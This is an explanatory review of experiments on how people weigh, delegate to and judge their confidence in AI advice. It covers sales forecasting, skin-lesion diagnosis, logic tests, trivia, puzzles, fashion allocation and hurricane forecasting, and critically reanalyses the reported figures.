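*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes a habit called naïve advice weighting, in which people take much the same weighted average of their own figure and the algorithm's every time, whether or not they have useful information of their own. A planner should depart from the algorithm's forecasts only when she has information it lacks, so an average weight can look reasonable and still be wrong in nearly every case.

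Suppose the planner always enters the midpoint between her own estimate and the model's forecast. For garden chairs, she expects sales of 1,000 and the model forecasts 1,400, but she knows that last April's promotion will not be repeated. She enters 1,200, and the shops sell 1,050. For parasols, she expects 600 and the model forecasts 800. She has no information that the model lacks, but she enters 700, and the shops sell 790. She followed the model too closely on the chairs and not closely enough on the parasols.

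In an online experiment, participants who predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions showed this habit, which raised their prediction error by 20 to 61 per cent. A second experiment told participants which inputs the algorithm used, but not how it worked. Error fell by 25 per cent because participants could better judge when to depart from the algorithm's predictions. If the planner knows that the model has no record of promotions, for example, she knows to correct for them.

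In a third experiment, researchers tried to stop people from averaging by having them use their private information only to adjust the algorithm's prediction. This reduced error by 34 per cent. The planner would start with 1,400, subtract the 350 she estimates the promotion added, and enter 1,050. For the parasols, she would have nothing to add and would enter 800. She no longer needs to make a complete forecast of her own, which the model does better. The method depends on her knowing that her information is new to the model. If the model had already allowed for the promotion, she would be subtracting it twice.

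Giving people more information about their adviser's quality does not solve the problem. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with help from seven artificial advisers. One adviser was more accurate than the participant and one was less accurate. Two differed from the participant in average confidence. A fifth adviser's confidence tracked whether it was right, while a sixth's was unrelated to whether it was right. The seventh matched the participant in accuracy, average confidence and how well confidence tracked accuracy. For every trial, the researchers calculated the best possible answer given the information the participant had at that moment.

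People gave some advisers more weight than others, which generally improved their answers. But their answers still fell well short of the best possible, especially with the better advisers. They overweighted their own judgement and confidence, and often failed to apply their general knowledge of an adviser correctly on a particular trial. Both errors persisted in a second experiment, in which the researchers told each participant the adviser's record and the participant's own. An accuracy figure on a label may therefore help less than one would hope, at least on a quick perceptual task like this one.

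### Telling good advice from bad

For yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a mole is malignant, researchers measure Schemmer and colleagues' standard of appropriate reliance with two rates:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the correct answer, out of all those in which she was wrong at first and the system was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps her correct answer, out of all those in which she was right at first and the system was wrong.

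Two scores can measure how well people rely on a system's advice. The first is the share of good advice they follow, and the second is the share of bad advice they reject. A person who always obeys the system scores 100 per cent on the first and 0 on the second, and a person who always ignores it scores the reverse, so scoring well on both requires telling good advice from bad.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, measured both rates among 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each doctor judged 24 sets of skin images by placing a slider between 0 (definitely benign) and 100 (definitely malignant), then saw the system's rating on the same scale and could move the slider. The researchers told the doctors that the system was 80 per cent accurate, and made it wrong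 on 5 of the 24 cases.

In 1,384 cases a doctor was wrong at first and the system was right, and the doctor switched to the correct answer in 139 of them, a relative AI reliance of 10.04 per cent. Relative self-reliance, the share of cases in which a doctor who was right at first kept that answer despite wrong advice, was 85.6 per cent (487 of 569). The doctors' accuracy rose by an average of one percentage point, to 65 per cent. They would have reached 79 per cent by copying the system every time.

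The second rate is less impressive than it looks, because doctors who rarely change their answers will keep the correct ones along with the mistakes. The average weight of advice was only about 0.1. It was slightly higher for correct advice than for incorrect advice, so the doctors showed a slight ability to tell the two apart.

The first rate probably makes the doctors look more stubborn than they were, because Küper and colleagues counted any answer between 41 and 60 as wrong, whatever the truth. Suppose a lesion is malignant. A doctor who starts at 30, sees the system at 80 and moves halfway ends up at 55, and the study counts her as not having switched. The rule can also count a small movement as following bad advice more easily than as accepting good advice. If she starts at 65 and the system wrongly shows 20, a weight of 0.15 takes her to about 58, and her correct answer becomes wrong.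 If she starts at 45 and the system correctly shows 80, the same weight takes her to about 50, which is still wrong. This does not affect the comparison with the 79 per cent, since the doctors' final answers fell far short of it.

Doctors who trusted the system more took up its correct advice more often, but they also abandoned more of their own correct answers. More experienced doctors tended to trust it less, with the opposite effect on both rates. Raising or lowering trust in general therefore reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, doctors need some sign of when a particular piece of advice is wrong. In this study they had only the picture and their own reading of it. The system's slider gave no such sign, because the researchers placed it at random within a narrow band, and it was no nearer the middle when the system was wrong.

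### Choosing what to hand over

A person who gets advice from a system still looks at each case. If she instead delegates some cases to it, she has to choose which ones, and the sensible rule is to hand over those she would get wrong.

Suppose a person has 100 pictures to classify and would get 60 right on her own, while the system gets 80 per cent right on any selection of them. If she hands over the 40 she would have got wrong, the system gets 32 of those right and together they score 92. If she picks 40 at random, she gets 36 of the remaining 60 right, the system again adds 32, and together they score 68. That is better than working alone but worse than the 80 she would get by handing over everything. Dividing the work therefore beats handing it all over only if she can tell which pictures she is likely to get wrong.

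*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which an AI was better than the participants at classification. Working with the participants improved the AI's results further, but only when the AI chose which cases to pass to them. When the participants chose which cases to pass to the AI, the combination brought no improvement. Fügener and colleagues attribute this to people misjudging which cases they will get wrong, so that they keep difficult cases they should hand over and hand over easy ones.

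Persuasion or a better track record could help someone who is reluctant to use a machine, but not someone who is willing to delegate and picks the wrong cases. An AI that calculates a confidence score for every case can simply hand over the cases with the lowest scores. This works as long as answers with low scores are more likely to be wrong.

### When the system shows its confidence

Many systems can display a confidence score next to their output, which can help the user judge a particular output without explaining it. The score is well calibrated if answers displayed at 70 per cent are right about 70 per cent of the time. It has high metacognitive sensitivity if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones. A system that is right on 66 pictures out of 100 and displays "66 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help the user decide which 34 answers to reject.

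*Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) measures sensitivity as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the score separates right answers from wrong ones no better than a coin toss, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Li and Steyvers show mathematically that a less accurate system with higher sensitivity can be the better adviser.

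For example, suppose a person is right 55 per cent of the time on her own. If a system is right 66 per cent of the time but its score doesn't help her tell which answers are wrong, and she has no other way to tell, the best she can do is follow it every time and be right 66 per cent of the time. Now suppose the system is right only 55 per cent of the time, but its score perfectly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. She can follow it when it is right and use her own judgement on the other 45 per cent of cases. If she is right on 55 per cent of those too, she will be right about 80 per cent of the time overall.

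Li and Steyvers tested the idea on 110 people, who watched coloured dots scroll past for three seconds and said which of four colours was the most common. They gave an answer and rated their confidence, saw the answer and confidence of one of five artificial assistants, and could then revise. Without help, participants answered correctly about 55 per cent of the time.

| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's sensitivity | Participants' accuracy after advice |
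|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 78% |

The weakest assistant, which was no more accurate than the participants, helped them more than three assistants that were right more often. The two with the sharpest scores did equally well, although by the same calculation the more accurate of them could have brought its users to about 84 per cent. Each group had only 21 to 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a small difference between those two.

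Unlike most real users, participants saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, so they could learn how informative the assistant's scores were. The chair planner has to wait weeks to find out how one forecast turned out. Buyers usually don't have to choose between accuracy and sensitivity. Li and Steyvers found that among older open-weight language models on a reading test, the more accurate ones generally had more sensitive scores, with a correlation of 0.84. Sensitivity also matters little when the user knows almost nothing about the task, because she should then follow the system whatever score it shows.

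Calibration is easier to repair than sensitivity, which is how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If answers given at "90 per cent" confidence are right only 70 per cent of the time, developers can relabel them as 70. Relabelling leaves the answers in the same order of confidence, so it doesn't improve sensitivity. Improving sensitivity typically requires changing the model or its training.

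The person's own confidence matters just as much, because she has to compare it with the system's. Li and Steyvers' rule is to follow the system when its answer is more likely to be right than one's own, and their calculations assume that people know how likely that is. Suppose a doctor feels 80 per cent sure but is right only 60 per cent of the time when she feels that way. If the system shows a well-calibrated 70 per cent, she will wrongly keep her own answer. She would switch if she learned that her "80" means 60. A doctor who underrates herself makes the opposite mistake, following a system less reliable than she is.

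Calibrating people's confidence in this way would correct a general tendency to rely on the system too little or too much. It would not show a doctor which of her answers are wrong, just as relabelling does not show which of a machine's answers are wrong. To tell them apart, she has to be more confident when she is right than when she is wrong, and Fügener and colleagues' delegators apparently lacked this self-knowledge. In Zonca and colleagues' experiments, how much accuracy people lost depended on both their calibration and their sensitivity, and they still overweighted their own judgement even when given an accurate account of their record.

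## Can people tell when their assisted judgement is wrong?

A planner who has settled on a figure with a model's help must decide whether to send the order or check the figure again. She will check if she has doubts, so it matters whether she has them when the figure is wrong. Researchers test this by having people answer questions with a system's help and say how sure they are of each answer, or how many they think they got right. They then compare these estimates with the marked answers.

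### Two measures of self-knowledge

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer ten questions and get seven right. After every answer they say how likely it is to be correct. Ana says 80 per cent every time. Ben says 90 per cent for each of his seven right answers and 40 per cent for each of his three wrong ones.

Ana was right 70 per cent of the time, so she is overconfident by 10 points. Ben's confidence averages 75 per cent, so he is overconfident by 5. Ben can also use his confidence to find his mistakes. If he had time to look up three answers, he would choose the three he felt least sure of and correct every error. Ana would have to choose at random, and would find about one error on average.

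Average overconfidence is only a rough guide to calibration, because overconfidence on some answers cancels out underconfidence on others. Every answer Ben rated at 90 per cent was right and every answer he rated at 40 per cent was wrong, so his 90 per cent ratings were too low and his 40 per cent ratings were too high.

Researchers often measure sensitivity with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a right answer gets a higher rating than a wrong one. Li and Steyvers applied the same measure to AI confidence scores. Seven right answers and three wrong ones can be paired in 21 ways. Ben rated the right answer higher in all 21 pairs, so his AUC is 1. Ana's pairs are all ties, which count as half, so hers is 0.5. Someone who ordered 13 pairs correctly and 8 incorrectly would have an AUC of 0.62.

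AUC can mislead when researchers compare people who have help with people who don't. As a task gets easier, a person's AUC tends to rise even if she is no better at monitoring herself, because her remaining errors fall mostly on questions where she had little to go on. A measure called meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime") corrects for this. d′ measures how well a person tells two kinds of thing apart, such as malignant and benign moles. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a perfect self-monitor would need to produce the same confidence ratings. If a doctor has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1, her ratings are only as informative as those of a perfect self-monitor who was half as good at diagnosis. Meta-d′ is best suited to choices between two options, but many experiments with AI systems use other kinds of question.

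### Estimating one's score on a logic test

In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test, with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) beside them on the screen. Participants had to ask ChatGPT at least one question per problem, and could copy the whole problem into the chat with a button. They rated their confidence in each answer and, at the end, estimated how many problems they had solved.

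The 246 participants solved an average of 12.98 problems with ChatGPT. An earlier sample of 3,543 people had averaged 9.45 on the same problems unaided, and ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65. People therefore did much better with ChatGPT than without it, but on average no better than ChatGPT alone. Participants thought they had solved 16.5, about 3.5 too many. Their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones, and the mean AUC was 0.62. For 36 participants, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

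Much of this overestimate may have come from overestimating ChatGPT. Participants' average guess for how many problems it would have solved alone was 17.7, about four too many. Fifty-nine per cent reported relying heavily on it, typically by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who copies most of her answers from a source she expects to get 17 or 18 right will naturally expect to score 16 or 17.

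In their second experiment, Fernandes and colleagues offered a small bonus for an accurate estimate, in case participants in the first had not bothered to keep track. The second experiment also had its own unaided group.

| | With ChatGPT (245 people) | Unaided (207 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.82 | 3.91 |
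| Average confidence when right | 86 | 78 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

People were still inaccurate with the bonus, but those without ChatGPT overestimated their scores just as much as those who used it. Confidence was about as poor a guide to errors in both groups. ChatGPT raised people's scores by 3.6 problems and their estimates of those scores by 3.5.

In the first experiment, the overestimate looked larger than in the earlier unaided sample. Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of work on AI and self-assessment, uses that experiment to illustrate a gap between performance and self-assessment that widens when people use AI. The gap did not widen in the second experiment, which had a better comparison group. Its results support the weaker conclusion that people can get better answers without getting better at spotting the bad ones.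 Their monitoring may even have become less efficient, since AUC would normally rise with the score, but the published figures are not enough to establish this.

Fernandes and colleagues also looked for the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves most. They used a statistical model to separate optimism that everyone shares from the extra error of people who lack the skill to judge their own work. They found this extra error in both unaided samples but no clear sign of it among people using ChatGPT. That conclusion depends on the statistical model, because in the raw figures from the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group still overestimated by 4.5 problems and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. ChatGPT had also narrowed most scores to a small range around 14, which left fewer differences in skill to misjudge.

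People who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, with a correlation of about 0.2 in both experiments. In Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, Welsch, one of the researchers, comments that AI literacy may be very technical and not much help in working with these systems. That may be true, but the correlation accounts for only about 4 per cent of the differences in how much people overestimated. Because participants rated their own literacy, those inclined to overrate their knowledge of AI may be equally inclined to overrate their test scores, so the result does not show that teaching people about AI makes them worse judges of themselves.

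### Who still says "I don't know"?

Participants in the logic test had to give an answer. In ordinary life people can also decline to answer, which is one of the most useful things self-monitoring lets them do. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this choice, with 3,132 participants.

Participants in the experiments got six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which almost always made up an answer because few people write about such details online. Participants could type a reply, say they didn't know or leave the box blank.

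In Study 1a, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while those who could ask the model declined 6 per cent. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so Study 1b used recordings of its wrong answers. In that study, people declined to answer 44 per cent of the questions without AI and 3 per cent with it.

The next three studies tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Studies 2 and 3, participants could choose whether to see the AI's answer, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do at the top of search results.

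| | No AI, no money | AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Study 2: answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3: declined to answer | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| Study 3: answered correctly | 28% | 11% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4: declined to answer | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |
| Study 4: answered correctly | 27% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

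Without money at stake, people who had the AI answered more questions than people without it but got only about a third as many right, so the AI must have led some of them to give up answers they knew or could have guessed.

Study 2 also measured confidence after every question. Without AI or money, people's confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 and they got 28 per cent right, so their average confidence was close to their actual accuracy. With AI, confidence averaged 75.9 and people got 10 per cent right.

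People regained some accuracy when money was at stake. In Study 3, those with access to the AI consulted it on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake, and they got more answers right. In Study 4, people could not avoid seeing the advice, but money still doubled their accuracy, so they must have overruled it more often. Money had less effect on their willingness to decline to answer. Under the payment rule, answering paid off only if they had a better than even chance of being right. In Study 3, people without AI roughly broke even. People with AI got 16 per cent right and about 76 per cent wrong, a loss of about 6 cents per question.

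Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline to answer more often, but less so if they had AI. Instead, where money increased "I don't know" answers, it did so by similar amounts with and without AI, so the large difference between the two groups remained.

### Following right and faulty answers

Film questions test memory, so people who do not remember a detail cannot check an answer, whereas anyone can work through a puzzle. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost 1.10 together and the bat costs 1.00 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

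Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident rationale. In the first experiment, 359 people worked with or without the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its correct answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

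Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, in which a person uses a tool for part of a job but keeps thinking about the whole. In practice, they counted a case as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and gave its faulty answer. Across the three experiments, people did this in 73 per cent of the cases in which they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong.

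These percentages exaggerate the chatbot's influence, because its faulty answer was the one people tend to reach without help. Many of those who "followed" it would probably have written the same thing anyway, and some may have thought hard about it first. The change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm. Unaided participants got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. With access to the chatbot, people got 71.0 per cent right on puzzles where it was correct and 31.5 per cent where it was faulty, so faulty answers lowered accuracy by about 14 points compared with working alone.

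In the first experiment, average confidence was 65 per cent without the chatbot and 77 per cent with it. About half of the chatbot's answers were faulty, so people with access to it got roughly 51 per cent right overall. They were therefore overconfident by about 26 points, compared with 19 for people working alone.

In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after each puzzle. They got 74 per cent right when the chatbot's answer was correct and 38 per cent when it was faulty, but their average confidence was around 82 per cent in both cases. These figures include puzzles on which people never opened the chat, so the difference in accuracy would be wider among those who did. Confidence was still somewhat informative, since people were more often right when they felt surer.

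Some participants in the third experiment were paid for right answers and told after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42 per cent of the faulty answers they saw, compared with 20 per cent in the group without payment or feedback, and also followed slightly more of the correct ones. They were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, though the design cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. They still did worse when a faulty answer was available, getting 46 per cent of puzzles right, compared with 64 per cent when they had to solve them alone.

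A plan can fail because something is missing, which a reader can easily overlook. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked 200 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a dinner party, and offered them a plan by GPT-4 from which the researchers had secretly removed one important step. The missing step appeared in 15 per cent of the plans by people who took the advice and 30 per cent of those by people who declined it. People who took the advice still covered more of the steps in a model answer, 55 per cent compared with 27 per cent. But participants chose whether to take the advice, and those who declined were already more confident planners, so the advice may not account for the whole difference.

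Among people who took the advice, those who had felt more confident in their own planning produced slightly less complete plans. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that AI output disrupts people's insight into their own performance. But the comparison is weak, because among people who declined the advice, completeness rose only slightly with confidence, and the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no relationship.

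### Where the extra confidence comes from

Psychologists have proposed several reasons why an AI's answer might make people overconfident, and have tested some more thoroughly than others.

One is that people take fluency as a sign of truth. Among people, those who answer promptly and in full sentences often do know the subject, but a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. Koch describes a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 participants judged a language model's answers. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. This is direct evidence about confidence in the model, which need not be the same as confidence in oneself. Length cannot be the whole explanation either, because Marcoccia and colleagues had instructed their model to answer briefly, and participants' confidence still more than doubled.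 (A good explanation can also leave people feeling that they understand the subject, which is a separate effect.)

People may also pick up the system's level of confidence. Koch reports a randomised experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. The effect lasted after the AI was gone, and immediate feedback on whether people were right only partly reduced it. This mechanism has perhaps the clearest test of those proposed, because the researchers varied the supposed cause and measured people's confidence in themselves.

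A third proposal is that people mistake the system's knowledge for their own. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, in which people who had searched the internet overrated how well they could explain things. Colombatto and colleagues' second experiment offers similar evidence. They assigned 300 people at random to receive AI advice or not, and those who received it became more confident in themselves as well as in the AI. In their first experiment, where people chose whether to receive advice, self-confidence rose more among those who declined it. The second result is better evidence of the effect of advice because the assignment was random. But participants reported how confident they had been in planning the event, and a person can reasonably feel surer of a plan she had help with without thinking she has become a better planner.

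Before the test in Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, participants guessed that they would solve 11.6 of the 20 problems on average without AI. After working through all 20 with ChatGPT, they again guessed 11.6. They had overrated their joint score and ChatGPT's ability, but using ChatGPT had not raised their estimate of their own ability.

The remaining proposal is that people miss errors when they skip the effort of working out an answer. Someone who works through a puzzle may hesitate between two answers or find that a sum won't come out, which gives her reason to doubt the result. Someone who pastes the puzzle into a chat window doesn't encounter these difficulties. Similarly, Shaw and Nave suggest that fluent and confident output weakens the signals that would normally prompt a person to think again. Their third experiment shows that people can scrutinise an answer when they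 have a reason to, but not what they notice when they do, or whether they had missed it before. A direct test would vary how much work people do before they see the AI's answer, then check whether doing more makes their confidence a better guide to their errors.

Nobody has yet separated the possible causes of the sharp drop in "I don't know" answers when people use AI. Marcoccia and colleagues list three, all consistent with their experiments. People may trust the AI, they may find it easier to commit to an answer once one is available, or the AI's fluency may cut off the doubt that would have made them pause.

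### When it is reasonable to feel sure

It is sensible to follow an assistant that is usually right, and people in these experiments had little reason to think theirs was unusually bad. Suppose an assistant gets 95 of every 100 puzzles right, and a user follows right and faulty answers at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. She would accept 88 right answers and 4 faulty ones, and reject 7 right answers and 1 faulty one. Seven of her eight rejections would be mistakes, so she would do better to accept everything. With an assistant that good, urging people to be more sceptical in general would mostly make them reject right answers.

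Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's reliance on their advice cannot count as sensible delegation because the advice was wrong. This doesn't follow, since participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the model would fail. That choice also affects the confidence figures. Suppose an assistant gets 76 per cent of all film questions right, and a user is 76 per cent sure of each answer she takes from it. She is perfectly calibrated, but she will look very overconfident if a researcher tests her only on questions the assistant gets wrong. The study's gap between 76 per cent confidence and 10 per cent accuracy therefore shows that people did not notice the AI was unusually unreliable on these questions, but it does not measure their overconfidence in everyday use. Fernandes and colleagues' result is more informative about everyday use because they did not arrange for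 the model to fail. They found that people with AI overestimated themselves no more than people without it.

The models were also weak by current standards. Fernandes and colleagues and Shaw and Nave both used GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. When Marcoccia and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash their film questions in July 2026, the newer models often answered correctly, though all three got the question about Monica's car wrong. People using better models would have fewer errors to miss, but that doesn't mean they would be better at noticing the errors that remain. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested what happens when the advice is usually right. People might check even less, because checking would rarely find an error.

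Film trivia and trick puzzles are also unlike most work. People who have forgotten a film detail have nothing to compare with the AI's answer, and people facing a trick puzzle have a wrong intuition that the faulty advice confirms. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, used a task in which people could see the evidence for themselves. They showed 295 participants 80 faces, half real and half computer-generated, with guidance that supposedly came from an AI or from other people. The guidance was wrong for half the faces.

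Participants given "AI" guidance agreed with it on average on 30.5 of the 40 faces where it was right and 17.9 of the 40 where it was wrong. The figures for "human" guidance were nearly the same. Pearson and colleagues conclude that people used the guidance strategically, relying on it more when it was useful. But people would show a similar pattern if they ignored it completely. In an earlier study without guidance, people classified 67 per cent of faces correctly. At that rate they would agree by chance with about 27 of the 40 correct labels and 13 of the 40 wrong ones. AI guidance therefore added about four agreements when it was right and about five when it was wrong, so it swayed people about as often in the wrong direction as in the right one. Participants still mostly relied on what they could see, and their overall accuracy, at 66 per cent, was no worse than without guidance.

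## What happens when forecasters work with models they cannot explain?

Forecasters may use the same model for years, whereas people in experiments usually work with an unfamiliar assistant for a single session. Forecasters also eventually learn what happened, and because a forecast is a number, they can measure its error and whether their own changes reduced it. If people can learn to use a model well without an explanation of its output, they should be able to do so under these conditions.

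### Changing a sales forecast

In many companies a computer system forecasts sales, and planners then adjust its figures by hand. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, compared more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, and more of them went in the wrong direction, which suggests planners were too optimistic.

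A planner who has just lost a big customer has good reason to cut a forecast sharply, but one who adds 2 per cent probably has no such news and is only adding her own error to the system's. An optimistic planner can make a forecast worse even when she is right that sales will beat it. Suppose the system forecasts sales of 500 garden benches and the shops sell 540. Any increase of less than 80 would have brought the forecast closer, but adding 100 makes it 60 too high instead of 40 too low.

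These planners knew what information their system left out, which users of newer systems often don't. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues explain in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006) that the usual method was a simple statistical one that used only a product's own past sales. Planners could therefore tell that a forecast did not include market news, even without knowing the reasons for a particular figure. When a machine-learning model also uses data on promotions and holidays, a planner cannot be sure whether the forecast already accounts for her news.

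Staff also override systems for reasons unrelated to what they know. IESE Insight, a business school's magazine, describes a study of seven sales campaigns at the fashion retailer Zara, where managers could change the prices a system recommended. Most managers departed from the recommendations more often when they had too many to check. Zara then revised its dashboards to show managers more clearly how much revenue they had earned. The new dashboards did not explain the system's reasoning, but the managers who had overridden it most began to follow it more.

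### Two models at a fashion company

In a field experiment, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) compared a model that staff could follow with one that they could not. Their paper, *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, stud, studied allocators, the employees who decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, identifies the company as Tapestry, which owned Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman. A store runs out of handbags if allocators send too few, but if they send too many, bags go unsold that another store could have sold.

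For half of the decisions, allocators received recommendations from an interpretable model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. If a store sold 10, 14 and then 18 bags, and the weights were 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, an allocator could work out the average, 15.2, on paper. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and other information, such as promotions and holidays. Allocators could not trace how this model reached its recommendations. Both models made recommendations that conflicted with the allocators' first judgement.

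When allocators felt very uncertain about demand, they accepted more recommendations from a model they couldn't interpret than from one they could, and they also did better with it. The two models performed similarly, so the difference came from how allocators used the advice. Overruling the interpretable model led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and lower revenue.

To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision makers, two managers and two of the algorithm's developers. They found two reasons. One was what they call overconfident troubleshooting, where people reject a recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand the process behind it. Allocators made up stories connecting the interpretable model's inputs to its output. For instance, an allocator who sees a recommendation of 15 bags might decide that last week's 18 were a fluke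 caused by a coach party, and send 12. The story could be true, but it is much easier to think of than to check. The machine-learning model gave allocators little to build such stories from.

The other reason was social proof, the tendency to take guidance from other people when unsure. The allocators could not question the machine-learning model's reasoning, but they knew that respected colleagues, who understood the job as well as they did, had helped to develop and test it. According to Brown, the researchers thought that both the colleagues' involvement and the impossibility of interrogating the model were needed to make allocators more accepting.

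The experiment is good evidence against the assumption that people always make better use of a model they can understand. It is weaker evidence against explanations, because the company never tested one. Allocators received either a simple rule or a complex model, and these differed in more than how easy they were to follow. The simple rule ignored promotions and holidays, so an allocator who noticed this had a sensible reason to correct it before a holiday weekend, even if allocators' corrections reduced sales overall. The colleagues' involvement also makes the comparison harder to interpret, since their reputation might have led allocators to accept a simple model too. A cleaner test would give all allocators the same machine-learning model and the same account of who built it, and give half of them explanations as well.

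The results also do not show that allocators could tell good recommendations from bad ones, since someone who accepted every recommendation would have done well too. Accepting recommendations as readily would have led to poor allocations if the machine-learning model had started making errors, for example by forecasting low demand at a store whose sales had stopped only because it was closed for repairs.

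In the online experiment on private information, by contrast, people did better once they knew which inputs an algorithm used, but they had information that the algorithm lacked. At Tapestry, seeing how the rule worked seems to have encouraged people to correct it whether or not they had extra information. This may explain why the results differed, but evidence from one company and interviews with ten decision makers is not enough to establish it.

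### Hurricane forecasts

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center publishes a forecast of each storm's position and maximum wind speed for up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare every forecast with a reconstruction of what the storm did. In 2025 the Center began using AI models, including one from Google DeepMind, in its daily work.

Traditional models use physics equations to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Hurricane specialist Michael Lowry explains in WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) that DeepMind's model starts from the current weather and applies patterns learned from weather data going back to 1940 and from records of past hurricanes. Lowry says in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) that forecasters don't know why the model gets a forecast right or wrong. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane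 researcher at the University of Miami, adds that this makes them a little uncomfortable, because "we like to know why you're getting the right answer".

The Center's *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's first-season forecasts with the official forecasts for the same Atlantic storms at the same times. Position errors below are in nautical miles and wind errors in knots.

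| Hours ahead | Position: official | Position: DeepMind | Wind: official | Wind: DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 17.2 | 17.3 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 20.4 | 21.9 |

Cangialosi and colleagues describe the model as slightly better than the official forecast on position at short range. This understates its advantage, since its position error at 72 hours was 18 per cent smaller. In the eastern Pacific, its position error at five days was 22 per cent smaller, but the official wind forecasts there were better at every range. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett says the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but the 2025 position figures don't support that.

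The gap has since grown. Lowry reports in WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that up to 6 September 2026, the model predicted storms' positions better than the official forecasts, by as much as 30 per cent at five days. The two were about level on wind speed. DeepMind reported in *Nature* in August that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

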